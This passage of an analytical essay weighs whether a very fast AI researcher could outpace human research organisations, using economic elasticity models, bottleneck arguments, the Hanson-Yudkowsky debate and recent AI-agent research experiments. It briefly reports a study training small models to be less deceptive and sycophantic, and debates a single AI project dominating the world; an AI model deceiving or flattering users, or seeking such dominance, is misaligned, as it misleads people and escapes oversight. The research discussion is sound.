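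Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas the earlier paper used one to three. The two sources presumably define research and training differently, but a 27-fold difference shows how little outsiders know about the most important input.

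According to Cunningham and colleagues, the best test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheap alternative is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The value comes from an existing model of AI automation and describes how well one research task can replace another. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs the automated researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, so it is of little use for estimating how long they would wait for results.

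### Can one formula cover such a large change?

Forethought doubts that estimates from other industries apply here. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a fast researcher could change it by a factor of 50 or 1,000. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than having workers think faster.

A forum commenter exposed the same weakness by holding staff constant and varying computing power instead. If AI companies had all their present staff but only one person with an abacus for computing, an elasticity of 0.67 would imply that modern chips could make progress at most four times faster. Hardly anyone would believe that, so the formula probably fails when one input changes by many orders of magnitude.

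Forethought's other main objection is that labs need experiments rather than computing power itself. When AI software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given kind. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't increase their number. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen sharply over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in AI software has not slowed.

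This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, since progress would then have slowed. It is weaker evidence against 0.5 or 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers in those years, who may have made up for the missing experiments.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, based mainly on conversations with AI researchers and on a judgement that a limit below ten would be implausibly low. The sceptics dispute the size of the limit, so this judgement is unlikely to persuade them.

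### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Most fields need far more than computing power. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed talking about "the marginal returns to intelligence". He wanted to know how much more intelligence helps with a particular task, how soon it helps, and which other factors limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. Farmers face the same kind of question when they hire another worker without adding land.

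Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models Amodei's question. In the model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and the least productive tasks hold back the rest. The parameter θ, which plays the same role as ρ, sets the strength of these bottlenecks. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, the value that corresponds to Amdahl's law. An earlier study he co-wrote found a median value of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams of people, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation.

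In the United States, wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings the rest. Suppose that everything in the non-wage third became infinitely productive. In Jones's model, progress would become only 2.25 times faster. This is the product of two equal gains:

- The human tasks used to account for two thirds of the time, so removing the rest makes the work 1.5 times faster.
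- The human tasks used to receive two thirds of the budget and now receive all of it, which makes them another 1.5 times faster.

If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need telescopes or centrifuges, the total gain would be 1.44.

The fast researcher would also take over tasks from people, which changes the result a lot. If infinitely productive machines did all the existing machine tasks and 25% of the human ones, progress would be four times faster. With 90% of the human tasks, it would be 225 times faster. A tenfold gain would require machines to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive they were. The fast researcher's speed therefore matters less than the range of tasks it can do, and it can't handle samples or examine patients unless it controls laboratory equipment.

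Jones uses past examples to argue that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up to match. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, won its creators a Nobel Prize but has done little to speed up drug design as a whole. These examples show that a huge improvement in one task can have little effect overall. They don't cover the case where one system takes over nearly all the thinking, for which Jones's own model allows very large gains.

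His limits may even be too high for fields with long waits. One of the two factors of 1.5 that make up the 2.25-fold gain comes from spending more money on the remaining tasks. That money can pay for more technicians, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

### How to wait less

A fast researcher could use its extra thinking to spend less time waiting for experiments, though that thinking also takes time. Forethought expects researchers with abundant thinking to design experiments better, make them smaller, and stop runs as soon as the outcome is clear.

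Return to the project with a waiting share of 10%, which a researcher at s = 50 completes 8.5 times faster than a person. If twice as much thinking reduces the waiting to a fifth, the speed-up rises to 18:

1 / (0.02 + 1.8/50) ≈ 18

But if the researcher has to think ten times as much to cut the waiting to a tenth, the speed-up falls to 5.3, so running the original experiments would have been faster. At s = 1,000, the same tenfold effort raises the speed-up from 9.9 to 53. Very high speed is therefore more useful than the simple form of Amdahl's law suggests, provided that thinking can replace experiments.

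Simulation is one way to replace experiments. In an extreme example from Forethought, a vast number of AIs do the arithmetic of a neural network in their own reasoning, so the experiment needs no separate computer. This would be absurdly inefficient, but it shows that thinking can in principle replace computing power without limit. Thinking can't replace a measurement in the same way. A simulation of a living cell is only as good as existing knowledge of cells, and an experiment is often necessary because that knowledge is missing. Simulations also take computer time, so they may shorten the wait without eliminating it.

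The researcher can also do theory while it waits. At s = 50, it would finish the thinking for the one-year project in about a week, then wait 36 days, or about five subjective years. It could spend that time on other problems or on preparing for every likely result, so that the next experiment starts at once. Working on other problems would raise its total output but wouldn't answer the original question any sooner. Its lead on that question over a human organisation that works on nothing else could therefore be smaller than its lead in total output.

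Most of these strategies still require access to machines. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical 2025 essay by an AI researcher, doubts that leading laboratories would give automated researchers free use of computing power worth billions of dollars, because they already have too little. They use most of it to make fairly predictable improvements to the next model. A fast researcher there would have to queue for computing power, and the share of its time spent waiting would depend partly on how managers ranked its requests. If it came up with 50 times as many ideas, it would have to discard most of them untested.

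### Mathematics and medicine

Jones expects superintelligence to bring enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development and particle physics. Even software involves some waiting, as with the automated tests in the Bun port. A mathematician needs no samples or instruments and can often start the next step as soon as the last one is done, so w should be close to zero in mathematics.

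But other mathematicians have to check the results before they can rely on them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

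If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 28 years. A hundred specialists could do it in under 15 weeks, if that many people had the right knowledge and could work on it full time. The two-week figure is an assumption, and the release is too recent for anyone to know how long the checking will take. The model's owner could let it build on unchecked results in the meantime, at the risk that one early error would invalidate every result that depended on it.

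In drug development, most of the delay comes from biology. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six of them for trials in patients. Then w is 60%, and a researcher with s = 50 would cut the total to about six years and one month. No speed could bring it below six years. Choosing better drugs to test would help more, because most candidates fail in trials. A researcher whose candidates succeeded twice as often would get twice as many useful drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug's trials would still take six years.

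## What top human ability adds, and whether speed can replace it

A researcher whose drug candidates succeed twice as often as competitors' is better than they are but no faster, while the fast researcher would be both better and faster. Someone who doubts that engineers can build an AI with von Neumann's ability might hope that enough speed would make up for the lack of it.

The best-known argument against this hope concerns a dog. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts it from Vinge:

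1. A dog cannot play chess at its normal speed, however long it has.
2. Speeding up a mind brings the same thoughts sooner, but no new kinds of thought.
3. So a dog that thinks a million times faster still cannot play chess.

The second step is the questionable one, because a mind with more time can also learn more. Walsh answers that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. But a faster mind can also get through that experience and training sooner, except for the parts that involve waiting. A better defence of the second step is that some minds can't learn certain things at all. Hall holds that chimpanzees would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they worked on it. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant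 might eventually understand human civilisation, but that understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

Walsh's argument shows that speed can't replace a missing ability. It doesn't count against a fast mind that already has top human ability, since that mind can do whatever the best researchers can do even at normal speed. Speed is very useful to a system that can already play chess, as it was for Deep Blue. Some problems may be as far beyond people as chess is beyond dogs. The fast mind could not solve those, but neither could any individual human in the rival organisation. Walsh also doesn't reject the comparison's first premise, that engineers can build such a mind. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he was arguing against the idea of runaway growth.

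### Would an IQ of 100 be enough?

The differences between people are much smaller than the difference between a person and a dog. Hall thinks that at least some of the variation in IQ is variation in speed. If all of it were, speeding up an average mind enough would make it a genius. He doubts this, because people generally believe that Leonardo, Newton and Einstein saw things that others would have missed however long they looked. He asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

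Hall leaves the question open. He chose an IQ of 140 because he thinks a research scientist needs about that much, and he notes in support that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. On the usual scale, however, only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more. Hall also concedes that IQ tests measure skills that correlate with innovation, not innovation itself. Walsh sees no reason why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point, though he accepts that there may be one at some level.

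Whether a fast mind of average ability could outpace a laboratory depends largely on whether it finds ideas more slowly than a top mind or can't find them at all. Suppose a top researcher has an 18% chance of solving a problem in a year of thought, and an average researcher has a 1% chance. At s = 20, the average researcher gets 20 subjective years in one calendar year and, if the chance is independent each year, does about as well as the top one. If the average researcher's chance is zero, no speed will help. Most research probably includes work of both kinds. A fast mind of average ability could process data and run standard tests, which would be worth a lot to a laboratory short of that labour, but it might never have the idea the project needed.

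### How far ahead are the best researchers?

There are few good measurements of q, a researcher's ability relative to the rival organisation's average. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that many career and intellectual outcomes roughly follow a *log-normal distribution*, in which most people have modest results and a few have very large ones. This pattern appears when several factors multiply. If scientific output is the product of motivation, intelligence, creativity and two other traits, someone 50% better than average on all five will produce 7.6 times as much.

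Output can therefore vary widely even when the differences in each trait are small. For the same reason, a machine with von Neumann's mathematical talent but very poor judgement about what to work on could have a low q.

Counting papers or citations is a poor way to measure q. Well-known researchers have more assistants, money and co-authors, so their yearly totals include other people's thinking. Citations also depend on how many people work in a field. Acceptance by a leading AI conference is partly luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. AI makes paper counts even less reliable, because a developer can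 easily generate many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

Forecasters of AI progress have instead estimated the gap in *research taste*, the judgement that tells a researcher which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagine two systems. Both work 30 times faster than the company's best people, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers:

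- A *superhuman coder* matches the best human at writing and running experiments, but people still choose most of the experiments. The forecast gives it a progress multiplier of 5, meaning that AI software improves five times faster than it would without AI.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best human at the whole job, including the choice of experiments. Its progress multiplier is 25.

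The forecast attributes another factor of five to the best human research judgement, since speed and the number of copies are the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their numbers rely heavily on intuition.

Their revised model, from the end of 2025, assumes that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. It also assumes that taste is log-normally distributed, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.5. If the pattern continued, the best researcher in a million would have about 7 times the median taste, and the best in a billion about 13 times. Only a survey of 12 people supports the shape of the curve, and it covered the range found in real companies, not people as rare as von Neumann.

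In a forum discussion of these forecasts, one participant estimated a gain of 6.25 from replacing a laboratory of median researchers with one made up entirely of top researchers, but only 2.5 from replacing a real laboratory. A real laboratory already has some top researchers, and their judgement guides everyone else's work. Measured against a real laboratory, the fast researcher's ability may therefore be worth much less than its lead over the median employee suggests. The q of about 10 for a von Neumann is only a reasonable guess.

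### Making a car 50% faster

Even a large gap in ability between ordinary and exceptional people might be easy for engineers to cross. One forum commenter found that finishing times in a half-marathon had a standard deviation of a little over 10%. If research ability varies as much as running speed, and von Neumann was four standard deviations above an ordinary person, he was about 50% better. The commenter compared getting from an ordinary person to von Neumann with making a car go 50% faster, and listed how long each 50% rise in the land speed record took.

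| Year | Record (mph) | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 40 | – |
| 1899 | 60 | 1 |
| 1904 | 90 | 5 |
| 1922 | 135 | 18 |
| 1927 | 200 | 5 |
| 1935 | 300 | 8 |
| 1964 | 450 | 29 |

The commenter took eight years as typical, then suggested that computing improves ten times faster than industry, which would cut the wait to about ten months. The commenter admitted that the exercise was by then becoming a parody of itself. Speeds in another sample of runners varied enough to put von Neumann at twice the average.

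Four standard deviations above average is too low for von Neumann, since about one person in 30,000 is that able and he would have a quarter of a million equals alive today. Putting him at six standard deviations, or about one in a billion, makes him 75% better instead of 50%, which adds less than half a step to the table. The assumption that research ability varies as little as running speed matters far more. If ability instead rises by a factor of 1.5 per standard deviation, the forecasters' figure, someone four standard deviations above average would be more than five times as able as the median, which is about four steps.

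The comparison also assumes that engineers improve an AI along the same scale on which people differ. Car makers could fit a bigger engine without knowing why one runner beats another. AI developers can train a bigger model, but its abilities may improve quickly in some parts of research and slowly in others. The comparison is a useful reminder that a rare human ability need not be hard to engineer, but it gives no basis for predicting when an AI will have that ability.

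### What if problems get harder too quickly?

The writer Ramez Naam objects that extra ability helps very little when problems' difficulty grows much faster than their size. In posts quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he gives the example of chemical modelling. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard because even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a molecule twice as large. The following table shows the effect on a system that could previously handle a problem of size 100.

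| Work needed for a problem of size N | Size with 10 times the thinking | Size with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| N² | 316 | 3,162 |
| N³ | 215 | 1,000 |
| 2^N | 103 | 110 |

Naam applies the N² row to the design of minds. By that rule, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so Naam concludes that growth would not run away. Gwern finds this baffling, since the AI could copy itself with almost no effort and produce a mind at 100% of its own level.

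Gwern's main reply is that each step from "hard problems" to "weak AI" is doubtful. The steep growth in the table usually applies to exact solutions of the worst cases, which people rarely need. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, trying every route is hopeless even for 30 cities, but researchers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.05% of the best possible length by 2007. They achieved these results by inventing better methods, and no realistic amount of speed would have made trying every route work. Naam's objection is therefore more damaging to speed than to ability, because extra speed moves a researcher to the right along one row of the table, while a good new idea can move the whole problem to an easier row.

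Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. The chess program Komodo would be expected to score 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The example is good evidence about contests but weaker evidence about research, because a researcher who beats a rival by a day may get all the credit while bringing the discovery forward by only a day.

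A human organisation faces the same hard problems, so the objection has limited bearing on whether an AI could outpace it. If thinking is the only bottleneck, a system that does 1,000 times as much thinking in the same time will solve any given problem 1,000 times sooner, whichever row applies. The rows determine how much larger a problem the system can solve in the time the organisation takes. On the N² row, it can solve a problem 32 times as large, and on the 2^N row, one that is barely larger.

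### A week of research by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether current AI systems have the ability the first premise requires. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from what a model was built for. AI agents, which are models that can use a computer by themselves, had to answer the questions and write their own papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate funds for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

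The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, apart from one software fault that the organisers had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But both papers failed. The authors gave the personas paper 2 and the data paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, though they found a few minor results interesting.

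The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the ideas too early and settled for weak negative findings. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never changed direction fundamentally afterwards, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

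If the agents had been faster, they would have produced the same papers sooner. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents would not have reached a positive result even with several more weeks. The agents had plenty of time but lacked judgement about what to try next.

A second run of the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

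A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same faults as the human graders did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, a fast system could write a thousand papers and keep the best one. This experiment can't show whether the reviewer can do this, because none of the papers it reviewed were good.

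### When a test can recognise success

The same model did much better when it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to make small language models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and read one another's results. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

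For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $128 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

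The comparison is uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues add that stronger researchers, with more time and resources, might have done better. Neither they nor Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, treat the result as a direct contest. Anthropic sees it as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

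On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human idea. If these figures use the same scale, the best human idea closed about 70% of the gap and the other five averaged about 10%. This sevenfold difference between the best researcher and the average of the others, all of them experienced, is rare evidence about q, though it comes from one problem, with one attempt per researcher.

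The agents needed little originality to win. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which they improved by trial and error. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. Each trial took half an hour of training, so faster thinking alone would have saved little time.

Many attempts can replace insight when a test shows which one worked. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, though someone still has to choose a theorem worth proving. In the alignment study, people chose the behaviours and the benchmarks that measured them. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests. For a failure that nobody can yet measure, they would have had no score to improve.

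## What human organisations can do that one mind cannot

The agents in the alignment study relied on people for almost everything except the search. People had built the language models and benchmarks, supplied the chips, and published the technique that most of the agents' sycophancy methods used. The members of an organisation get this kind of help from one another and from suppliers. The fourth premise, that an organisation gains less from extra people than a mind gains from extra speed, depends on how much that help is worth.

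Division of labour is the most familiar benefit. The Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. A fast mind could partly compensate by learning the specialities in turn. At s = 50, a four-year degree would take about a month and twelve of them just under a year, though skills that need laboratory practice would take longer.

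An AI that had learned every speciality would still need equipment. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argues that the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that they are unlikely to give it up soon. He lists a "local singularity", along with space colonies, among dreams of a future in which one part of the economy hardly needs the rest. A laboratory buys its chips, chemicals and electricity from thousands of other firms. However fast the AI worked, it would have to buy them too and wait for the suppliers to deliver.

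An organisation can also try many approaches at once. If each of 100 researchers has a 1% chance of solving a problem this year and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the 100 people are pursuing only ten different ideas, and each idea has a 1% chance however many people work on it, the chance falls below 10%. A colleague with a different background may also notice an error that the author keeps overlooking, whereas copies of one mind would tend to overlook the same errors.

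### Where individuals get stuck

Hall thinks the scientific community is the best evidence that learning can continue without limit. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Individuals can commit new facts to long-term memory only slowly. They probably also have a limited total memory, and they age and die.
2. The scientific community escapes these limits, because new members carry on from old ones. There seems to be no upper bound on what it can eventually learn.
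3. Every learner needs a bias, meaning assumptions about which explanations to try first. A strong bias makes learning faster but can trap the learner in a *local maximum*, a position that any small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.
4. Individuals often have the wrong bias. A community can try many biases and eventually find one that fits the problem.
5. AIs would therefore have to reach the level of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them, before self-improvement could continue without limit.

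Hall concludes that any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined. The limits in the first step of his argument don't apply to an AI that doesn't age and can store whatever it reads, so his case against a lone fast mind depends on the third and fourth steps. He asks whether a single individual, even one with no limits on learning speed or lifespan, might become too set in its ways to learn more.

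Whether a group has an advantage over a single fast mind depends on whether that mind can abandon an assumption. Suppose there are ten possible starting assumptions, and only one leads to the solution. If twenty people each pick one at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them picks the right one. A single mind that picks one and never gives it up has a 10% chance, however fast it works. But a single mind that drops each assumption when it fails will reach the right one by the tenth attempt, and at high speed it may do so before the twenty people finish their first. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested never fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, so they behaved more like the mind that keeps its first assumption. However, this evidence comes from two runs of one model, and later models may be more flexible.

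Hall's example of a scientist who broke with orthodoxy is Alfred Wegener, who proposed that the continents drift. The example doesn't clearly favour communities, because Wegener was right and most geologists rejected his idea for decades, accepting it only in the 1960s, long after his death. The community's advantage was that it could include someone who disagreed with it and could later change its view.

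The community in this argument need not be human. Hall himself says that anyone who can build a human-level machine can also build one that emulates the scientific community. But running more copies may not produce a useful range of biases. In the alignment study, several agents worked on sycophancy at once, but nearly all kept to the same technique. Engineers would probably have to give the copies different training or instructions.

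In a later essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall distinguishes a person's IQ, which stays fairly stable through life, from the knowledge of the scientific community, which grows. Scientists today may have a lower average IQ than those of Galileo's time, because there are so many more of them, but they have far better instruments, methods and theories. Hall expects self-improving AI to grow as the scientific community does, but faster. Its knowledge would follow the same curve as in a purely human future, but reach each point earlier.

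He imagines one robot whose head contains 100,000 minds, each equal to a very able human but running 100 times faster. He would call the result a "hyperhuman intellect", but says those humans could have understood everything it understood, given enough centuries. He denies that the AI would be a new kind of mind, but accepts that it would be much faster. A system that by 2040 made the discoveries humans would otherwise have reached in 2100 would have outpaced human science by any ordinary standard.

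Faster thinking would probably change more than the dates of discoveries. Mathematics involves almost no waiting, while a drug trial may take six years, so some discoveries would be sped up much more than others. Fields that now advance together would advance at different rates, and each would have to manage without results it would otherwise have had from the other.

### One project against the economy

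In a series of blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single project could outrun everybody else. They were debating a "local" intelligence explosion, in which, as Hanson describes it, one AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the AI's design and then improve very quickly. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes this description.

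Hanson compares a self-improving AI to an imaginary company called UberTool. The company uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case to a self-improving AI that Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart's project. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team followed the plan for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that much would have changed if the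 team could have travelled through time to see modern software. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* argues that if systems with many interacting parts tend to improve gradually, then the world economy, which has more parts than anything else people have made, should improve the most gradually.

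In a 2006 mailing-list message, *Two draft papers*, Hanson addresses the objection that an AI could share ideas internally far more easily than people can share them with one another. He points out that a person can also share an idea with themselves much more easily, and with fewer errors, than with a colleague. But most innovation still comes from ideas that pass between people, because one person produces so few compared with the whole economy. The AI's advantage at internal sharing would therefore have to be enormous.

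High speed makes this problem worse in one respect. At s = 50, the outside world produces only about a week's worth of new research in each of the AI's subjective years. The AI could read everything in print, but after that it would have to generate most of its new ideas itself or wait for people to publish theirs.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's plan failed because the feedback was weak. Better tools helped the team somewhat, but they left the brains that designed the tools unchanged, whereas an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing. He distinguishes three possibilities:

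- Progress is smooth enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even if the competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- Progress is steeper, so a leader who keeps secrets can come to dominate, but sharing keeps the competitors close together.
- Progress has cliffs, or is naturally hard to share. One more discovery may then let a participant dominate even after everyone has shared. A participant might also leave the agreement and go on reading everyone else's published results while hiding its own.

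Yudkowsky puts AI in the third group, and Hanson replies that claiming AI is so different from every earlier technology requires a very good argument. According to Hanson, a leader's advantage grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when one win helps to secure the next. It shrinks when competitors copy one another or use the same standards, and when they need inputs from one another, because some of the winner's gains then go to the rivals that supply it. He believes that farming and industry produced less lopsided outcomes than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more.

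The historical evidence supports Hanson on tools that people build and use at human speed. It is weaker evidence about a mind that runs 50 times faster, because no such competitor has existed. His argument also concerns a project that has to beat the whole world. A single laboratory depends on outside ideas as heavily as the AI would, and both can read the same journals. The AI could pull well ahead of that laboratory and still contribute only a small share of the world's progress.

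### Kasparov against the World

Groups combine some abilities much better than others. Arbital contrasts aircraft design, which divides into thousands of parts, with Go. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have had its strongest Go player choose the moves, but its other employees would have added little, and it would have lost to the world champion. Arbital suggests business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are often worse strategists than their smartest employee. They also have no basic speed advantage over their members, because hiring more people doesn't make anyone think faster.

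Arbital's other example is a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played White over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on every move. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move and the World Team had 36, which included time for four young analysts to recommend moves, members to argue on a public forum, and the organisers to check the votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

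The game was much closer than the result suggests. On the tenth move the World played an idea that did not appear in any recorded game and opened up the position. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old analyst who had found the move, then collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of variations. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play. Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

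The World turned a drawn position into a losing one on its 54th move. One analyst recommended a move that would have kept the draw, and two others recommended a different move that would also have kept it. Krush recommended a third, which lost, and the voters chose hers. The group failed to recognise the right answers its own analysts had found. A more capable decision-maker, or more time for checking, might have prevented the mistake.

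Organisation seems to have made a large difference too. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd in a similar vote. The 1999 team had analysts, a forum and Krush's tree, and it held a stronger opponent to a drawn position for 50 moves. But the two games had different opponents and voters.

Kasparov's win over the World shows that 50,000 people do not automatically outplay the best individual. How far apart the two sides were is unclear from one game, and a slightly different vote would probably have produced a draw. The conditions were also uneven, since the World used chess programs, while Kasparov had two grandmasters to consult and later admitted reading the World's forum discussions. The game is limited evidence about organisations, because very few of them decide by a public vote of everyone who turns up.

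Chess also differs from most research in that one bad move can waste fifty good ones, whereas a laboratory can usually keep its good results when one project fails. In the parts of research that do resemble chess, such as choosing which problem to attack, a von Neumann would compete with the organisation's best strategist rather than its average employee. It might have an advantage even at normal speed, though a smaller one than one would expect from a q of 10.

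### Are organisations already superintelligent?

The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations, and he considers the risk from a technological singularity very small. A forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, argues that organisations have goals, are often far better than any individual at achieving them, and can make themselves more intelligent by buying computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. By this argument, if every superhuman intelligence that tries to improve itself must undergo an intelligence explosion, one would expect organisations to have done so long ago.

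Muehlhauser told the post's author that organisations don't count because they are not as versatile as people. An oil company can drill wells better than anyone, but it isn't the best at composing music or proving theorems, and the size of its members' skulls limits the size of their brains. The author replied that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that organisations also think using warehouses full of computers.

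Arbital's better answer is that a company can't redesign the human brains that supply almost all of its intelligence. It can change its procedures, but this often leads to more bureaucracy. Very few companies have even tried internal *prediction markets*, in which employees bet on future events and the prices reflect their combined forecast. Arbital suspects that the forecasts would often embarrass overconfident managers. An AI might be able to change the algorithms it thinks with and run copies of itself that cooperate far more closely than employees do.

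This explains why organisations have not improved explosively so far. It is less convincing about their future, because a company that hands more of its thinking to AI can improve that thinking too.

### Why doubling the staff doesn't double progress

The first reply to the forum post was that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. Someone answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be true, because an organisation that gains little from each new employee can still become very powerful by hiring a large number of them.

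Economists use the *parallelisation exponent*, λ, to describe how research effort grows with the number of people working at the same time. The effort of N people is N^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of people doubles the effort. At lower values, each new person adds less than the one before.

| λ | Gain from doubling the staff | Staff increase needed to double the effort | Effort of 1,000 people, in single researchers |
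|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 times | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 2.5 times | 178 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 times | 32 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 16 times | 6 |

One reason for the loss is duplication. Two teams may pursue the same discovery, either unknowingly or because each wants to be first, and the slower team's work then adds little beyond a check on the winner's. Duplication wastes less effort on problems so hard that most attempts fail, because a second independent attempt is then more likely to be needed.

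Communication also takes more effort as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 people form nearly half a million. Managers limit the number of conversations by dividing people into teams, much as engineers divide large databases into parts. According to a participant in the same forum discussion, the total cost of running such a database can grow in proportion to n log n, where n is its size, so going from a thousand units to a million would only double the cost per unit. This works when the units can work almost independently. Researchers often can't, and explaining a half-formed idea to a colleague takes much longer than looking up a record.

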